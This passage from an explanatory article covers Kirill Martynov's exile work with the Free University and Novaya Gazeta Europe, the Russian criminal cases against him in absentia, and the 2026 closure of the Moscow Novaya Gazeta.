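The ban did less damage than one might expect. The number of courses fell by about a quarter from the previous autumn's record, but student numbers fell by only 10 to 12 percent in the first year, according to a 2026 report on Russian education in exile by CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. The true effect may be larger, because the university had been growing fast and might otherwise have kept growing. CEPA also reports up to 300 instructors and about 20,600 "graduates" over five years, a word it puts in quotation marks because the university awards no degrees. Someone who took three courses may have been counted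 three times, and outsiders cannot easily check any of these totals while the university has to hide its students' names.

Martynov told T-invariant that the designation had some advantages. European institutions tended to suspect Russian exiles of being double agents, and the Free University now had a "certificate" from the Russian state showing otherwise. But he admitted that even if the university gained accreditation abroad, students in Russia would have to avoid receiving any official documents from it. This is a serious problem for his old plan, because a diploma from a banned university is evidence of an offence, and the students who most need the Free University could not safely hold one.

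In practice, the university has stayed closer to Huseynov's cooperative. CEPA's study of seven Russian higher education projects in exile suggests that this has helped it reach people in Russia. The projects with the fewest formal ties to a host country tended to have the highest share of students living in Russia. Those that offer recognised degrees have to meet local rules, often teach in English, and mostly serve people who can leave Russia. Martynov was right that a letter of recommendation is no substitute for a degree, particularly for someone who wants a career abroad. But a university of this kind has so far had to choose between giving a few students a degree and teaching thousands without one.

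The Faculty of Liberal Arts and Sciences in Montenegro, which former Shaninka teachers founded in 2023, chose to offer degrees and gained Montenegrin accreditation a year later. Its three-year bachelor's programme, taught mainly in English, cost 5,000 euros a year, according to T-invariant's *Russian academia in exile*. Russia declared it "undesirable" too in August 2026, according to Meduza's *They left Russia to keep teaching* (2026). Martynov had predicted in 2023 that the state would apply the label more and more freely. Using OVD-Info's data, CEPA counts 53 "undesirable" organisations in education and research by 2025, up from five in 2021.

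The Free University was still teaching in 2025, when its website carried an outline for a course on the history of academic freedom, from medieval universities to digital control. It also publishes books and journals and holds conferences, according to Lukyanova's *What's the university of the future?*. Martynov had only a small teaching role there by 2023, but Russian investigators cited his part in founding it when they opened a criminal case against him in 2024.

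The Free University's weak point is now its internet connection with students in Russia, who need virtual private networks and encrypted messaging to study safely. The authorities are blocking more of both. The exile projects are also short of money, and CEPA found that on average they could plan only one or two years ahead.

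## Novaya Gazeta Europe and prosecution in Russia, 2022–2026

On 26 February 2022, Martynov taught a class on Kant and the war. By his own account, he lost his last university post in Russia because of it. He told Universitetsavisa that it was "quite easy" to link Kant to what Putin had done. Kant held that nobody may treat other people merely as means, and wrote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that no state may interfere by force in the government of another. Martynov left Russia within days of the class.

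His newspaper kept publishing for another month. At the start of the war, Novaya Gazeta published an issue in Russian and Ukrainian with the headline "Russia is bombing Ukraine", according to Al Jazeera Journalism Review. The authorities demanded that it remove all content that described the invasion as a war. Davies (2026) reports in *The quiet death of Novaya Gazeta* that the paper asked 4,460 paying members whether it should continue under censorship or suspend work, and that 94 percent wanted it to continue. Within days Putin signed a law under which "false information" about the army could bring 15 years in prison. The paper suspended publication on 28 March, after warnings from the state media regulator.

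### Starting again in Riga

Planning for a new outlet began the same day. Martynov believed the Kremlin was going to destroy the newsroom anyway, so its journalists could either wait or leave and start again. He met colleagues arriving at Riga's main bus station and helped them find housing and money. The founders had small savings but no investors, legal registration or bank account, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022). They opened a Telegram channel on 7 April and a website on 20 April. In his launch editorial, Martynov (2022) wrote that Russia had "essentially banned professional journalism" and promised to tell the whole truth about the war "regardless of what the Kremlin thinks about it".

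Martynov insisted that the outlet was independent of Novaya Gazeta "both legally and in practice". He said in The Moscow Times' *Novaya Gazeta Launches European Edition in Bid to Dodge Kremlin Censorship* (2022) that nobody would work for both and that Riga would have its own editorial council and guidelines. Citing safety, he would not say whether Muratov had helped set up the outlet. The separation presumably protected the people still in Moscow, whom the authorities might otherwise have held responsible for articles written in Riga. It also reflected the facts, since Novaya Gazeta's managers and investors had stayed behind and the journalists in Riga elect their editor-in-chief, according to the first-anniversary editorial, *Novaya will not be stopped* (2023).

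The two newsrooms still shared articles. For the anniversary, the Riga staff published a Russian-language issue that included a Moscow reporter's story about Siberians without natural gas. Less than three months later, Russia banned the Riga outlet, and sharing articles became dangerous for the Moscow staff.

The main edition is in Russian. The English edition publishes translated and adapted articles about Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, as well as articles commissioned for it, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *About*. The staff also produce podcasts, videos and data investigations, and have printed individual issues for the Baltic states and Germany. In 2022 Martynov was considering a Latvian edition. He wanted to show local people that the newcomers had no "imperialist complex" and did not expect everyone to speak Russian, a sensitive matter in a country the Soviet Union had annexed. By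 late 2026 the site offered a newsletter with a Latvian title, but its editions were still only in Russian and English.

Russia blocked the website nine days after it opened, for "spreading fake news about the Russian army". Readers there have since needed a virtual private network to open it, or have followed the outlet through Telegram, YouTube or email. On the sign-up page for its newsletter, *It's Novaya Again* (2022), the outlet promised that whatever trickery the Kremlin invented, "the e-mail will still work". Martynov said in a lecture in Sweden in November 2022 that 3 to 4 million Russians, or between 2 and 3 percent of the population, still reached the site each month, according to the summary in Baltic Worlds' *Russian journalism in Exile* (2023). He said Novaya Gazeta had as many readers in a single day just after the invasion. Those days were exceptional and both figures are his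 own, but the journalists clearly lost a large part of their audience because of the block.

Telegram has also become less reliable. In spring 2026 Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that the Kremlin had decided to ease its blocking of the app as Putin's ratings fell.

The staff in Riga do not give out their address, take photographs from the office windows or reveal their plans. Reporters can choose whether to publish under their own names. Martynov uses his, and said at the launch that it was "too late for me to be afraid of a criminal case". He thinks the people who report from inside Russia run a far greater risk, because the police could arrest them at any time. He calls their work "shadow journalism". They send material from all over the country without credit or a contract, so the police have less evidence to find, but the reporters lack an employee's rights. Belarusian colleagues warned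 him not to rely on this for long, saying that they too had once had a few such reporters in each place and now had none.

Novaya Gazeta Europe gets some of its money from readers. In June 2022 three Swiss citizens founded an association, Friends of Novaya Gazeta Europe, whose members can vote on its affairs. The basic annual fee was 60 Swiss francs or euros, matching Muratov's age at the time, and rises by one franc or euro each year. The association's rules require donors to register any donation above 10,000 before making it. A thousand basic members would have brought in 60,000 francs a year, enough to pay about three people the average Latvian wage. A newsroom of this size therefore needs many thousands of members or other large sources of income, but a breakdown of its budget is not readily available.

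### Aims and political positions

Martynov told Universitetsavisa in 2023 that he was trying to provide a normal education to students in Russia and free information to the public. In the long term he wanted the "normalization of Russia", by which he meant democracy and a life without mobilisation, propaganda, censorship and rule by the security services. He did not much care whether the present state survived. If things went on as they were, he said, Russians would have to find "some other states, some other political organization".

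He also called the war senseless on demographic grounds. Russia's median age is slightly over 40, so the country lacks the young people to fight the war. The state has partly made up for the shortage by paying older men large sums to enlist, but this does not make the losses easier to replace.

In the Swedish lecture he was fairly forgiving towards Russians who believe the propaganda. He said they prefer to go on "sleepwalking" because facing the truth would also mean facing the danger to their families. He thought Putin had exploited a "post-imperial trauma" and predicted that defeat in Ukraine would create a greater one.

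In March 2025 Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) also criticised the American government, in an editorial opposing the Trump administration's decision to close Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Voice of America and the Wilson Center, on the grounds that such projects had helped curb dictatorships for decades. The editors had some stake in the matter, since the Wilson Center lists Martynov among its experts and Russian exiles often appear on these stations. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty was still broadcasting in September 2026, when its Russian service interviewed Martynov about the absurdity of life in Russia.

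The title of a spring 2026 episode of "Terrible News" describes the destruction of the internet as an attempt to take away people's feeling that they are not alone. If that is right, blocking also harms Russians who already know the truth about the war, because they can no longer see how many others agree with them.

### Prosecution in absentia

The Russian authorities have taken these main steps against Martynov and his outlet since he left:

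| Date | Measure | Legal ground | Effect on someone abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2022 | "Foreign agent" status | Foreign agent legislation | Must label posts; risks fines and later criminal charges |
| 28 June 2023 | Outlet declared "undesirable" | 2015 law on undesirable organisations | Running the outlet becomes a crime |
| 19 September 2024 | Criminal case | Criminal Code, Article 284.1 | Faces arrest on return; place on the wanted list |
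| 22 April 2025 | Six-year sentence | Article 284.1, part 3 | Faces prison on return or extradition |
| 14 October 2025 | Anti-War Committee case | Articles 278 and 205.4 | Faces a possible life sentence; contacts in Russia at risk |
| 17 November 2025 | "Terrorists and extremists" register | Pending terrorism case | Loses access to money in Russian banks |

In May 2023 Martynov was fined under the "foreign agent" rules over a joke. He had commented on a post by a former fellow student, who wrote that Kirill belonged in a maximum-security prison with hard labour, books and chess (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023). The rules have since become stricter. In September 2025 the lower house of parliament voted to make "foreign agents" criminally liable after a single administrative violation, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group.

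The "undesirable" designation did more damage to the outlet. Prosecutors accused the outlet of spreading "tendentious information", including false reports of war crimes and repression. The editors replied that nothing harmed Russia more than the war. They asked readers in Russia to keep reading but to delete links to their articles and stop quoting them. The committee warned at the time that sharing the outlet's work or donating to it had become an offence. The outlet therefore cannot safely ask for money from readers in Russia, the audience it most wants to reach.

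In April 2024 Andrey Lugovoy, a member of parliament, called for an investigation into Martynov. A British public inquiry had found that Lugovoy took part in killing Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, in London in 2006. That September, investigators opened a criminal case against Martynov over Novaya Gazeta Europe and the Free University. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that the BBC's Russian service thought it was probably the first such case against the editor-in-chief of an "undesirable" outlet. Martynov said the case had "elements of comedy". He said he was still teaching philosophy and working in the media, as he had before the war, but the state had "gone off the rails".

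In November a Moscow court ordered him detained for two months, starting from the day Russia takes him into custody. T-invariant put his maximum sentence at nine years, although running an "undesirable" organisation carries at most six. Investigators probably counted two offences, one for each organisation. Russian courts can combine sentences up to one and a half times the longest term available, or nine years in this case. Prosecutors asked for seven years, and the court sentenced him to six and banned him from administering websites for three, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025).

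Martynov said "the Russian Federation has declared my entire life a crime" in The Barents Observer's *Editor of Novaya Gazeta Europe sentenced in absentia to 6 years*. He called the website ban a "digital detox" and wondered how he could use his "ominous status" to help colleagues. He found it curious that he was the first editor convicted merely because an independent outlet existed. Meduza (2025) reported that in December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced its publisher, Galina Timchenko, to five years on the same charge.

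Martynov planned to appeal and expected the case to reach UN committees. The European Court of Human Rights could not have heard it, because the court can judge Russia only for events up to 16 September 2022, six months after its expulsion from the Council of Europe. In *Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* (2025), the court still ruled on 162 applications from people and media organisations that Russia had punished for statements about the war. Of the measures in the table, only Martynov's "foreign agent" status is early enough for the court to consider. The UN Human Rights Committee can still hear complaints against Russia but cannot enforce its findings.

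A sentence in absentia leaves him free as long as he stays out of Russia and of countries that might extradite him. European states normally extradite people only for acts that are also crimes under their own law, which editing a newspaper is not. The Barents Observer reports that after the criminal case opened, he travelled to Kirkenes, a Norwegian town close to the Russian border, to meet local editors. By October 2025 Russia had arrested or convicted 66 media workers in absentia since the invasion, according to Reporters Without Borders figures that the EU's asylum agency cites in *Journalists in exile*.

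Russian police can reach exiled journalists' relatives in Russia more easily than the journalists themselves. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that in April 2025 police searched the Moscow homes of relatives of Ilya Azar, another of its journalists, and questioned his mother. The case concerned a group of former local politicians, not the outlet, but police could do the same to the family of anyone who works for it in Riga.

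The most serious charges concern the Anti-War Committee, which Russian exiles founded in February 2022. The FSB, Russia's security service, accuses 23 members of attempting to seize power by force and of involvement in a terrorist community. The accused include the former oil tycoon Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the philanthropist Boris Zimin, and Elena Lukyanova, who founded the Free University with Martynov. The FSB also says the committee's founders financed Ukrainian paramilitary units. Khodorkovsky denied this, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Charges Khodorkovsky, Other Exiled Dissidents With 'Terrorism'* (2025).

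The FSB based its case partly on two public acts, according to The New Times' *FSB initiated a criminal case against the «Anti-War Committee of Russia»* (2025). One was a declaration adopted in Berlin in April 2023, which the FSB says called for the removal of the present government. The other was the creation in October 2025 of a platform for the Russian opposition at the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. Neither amounts to a violent plot, since many opposition movements call for the end of a government without planning to take power by force. The FSB named Martynov but did not specify what he allegedly did. The biologist Evgeny Kunin (also spelled Eugene Koonin), another of the accused, told T-invariant that he had not been particularly active in the committee, which suggests that membership alone was enough to be accused. The Anti-War Committee called the case the Kremlin's reaction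 to the new platform.

Amnesty International's *Russia* (2025) warns that the case endangers colleagues and relatives in Russia who keep in touch with committee members. Justice for Journalists notes that the asterisk beside Martynov's name in the register of "terrorists and extremists" marks a terrorism charge, so his listing probably follows from the same case. Russian banks must freeze the accounts of people on the register. The freeze may have little effect on him in exile, but anyone in Russia who sends him money now risks being accused of financing terrorism.

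### The end of the Moscow newspaper

The journalists who stayed in Moscow kept working under growing restrictions. A court cancelled the newspaper's registration in September 2022, and the authorities blocked its website and declared several of its journalists "foreign agents". On 9 April 2026 police searched the office for 13 hours, according to The Moscow Times' *Novaya Gazeta's Dmitry Muratov* (2026). They also arrested the investigative reporter Oleg Roldugin over alleged misuse of personal data, which he denies.

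On 30 October the newspaper announced that it would close, in a statement titled "They have killed us". It had lost its office of 29 years and its system for receiving money from readers. Staff held a last meeting on 9 November and took down the portraits of their murdered colleagues. Meduza (2026) reported that the Kremlin called the closure "a normal process of turnover". The closure did not affect Novaya Gazeta Europe.

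Davies writes that censorship had barred the Moscow newsroom from covering the war. In his Swedish lecture, Martynov gave the example of the Russian army's withdrawal from the Ukrainian city of Kherson in November 2022. For a journalist in Russia, welcoming the retreat counted as criticising the war, and regretting it counted as criticising the army. The Riga outlet could cover such events freely. Its correspondent in Kyiv wrote about Bucha, where Russian soldiers killed civilians, and its data team investigated the seizure of property in occupied Ukraine.

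Both websites were blocked, so staying did not give the Moscow staff free access to Russian readers either. Staying did let reporters travel openly around the country and sign their work, and until the last weeks readers could support them legally. Vera Slavtcheva-Petkova, a journalism researcher who visited the newsroom in 2014, told Davies that its staff felt a duty to help every reader who contacted them, which is much harder from Riga. The members also voted for the paper to keep working, though they could choose only between accepting censorship and suspending publication, and they voted before the 15-year prison terms became law.

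Some critics thought that a newspaper unable to report on the war could no longer do its job. Martynov said something similar about himself in an interview in Kirkenes, the title of which was that one cannot compromise with one's conscience when rockets are hitting a neighbouring country's cities. But there is little sign of open criticism between the two newsrooms. The 2023 anniversary editorial said that the Moscow office "heroically stands tall", and Martynov told his Swedish audience that it was hard to understand how Muratov had endured it all.

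Leaving Russia was the better choice for anyone who wanted to report on the war itself, and the Moscow paper's closure has strengthened the case for it. But leaving shifted much of the danger to the anonymous contributors still in Russia, who could go to prison for their work, while Martynov will probably never serve the sentence he receives for it.

At the last meeting, Sergey Sokolov, the Moscow paper's editor-in-chief, told his staff that the newspaper no longer existed but its journalists did, and that they had to find a new form for their work. The journalists who remain in Russia risk prosecution if they openly work for their former colleagues in Riga.
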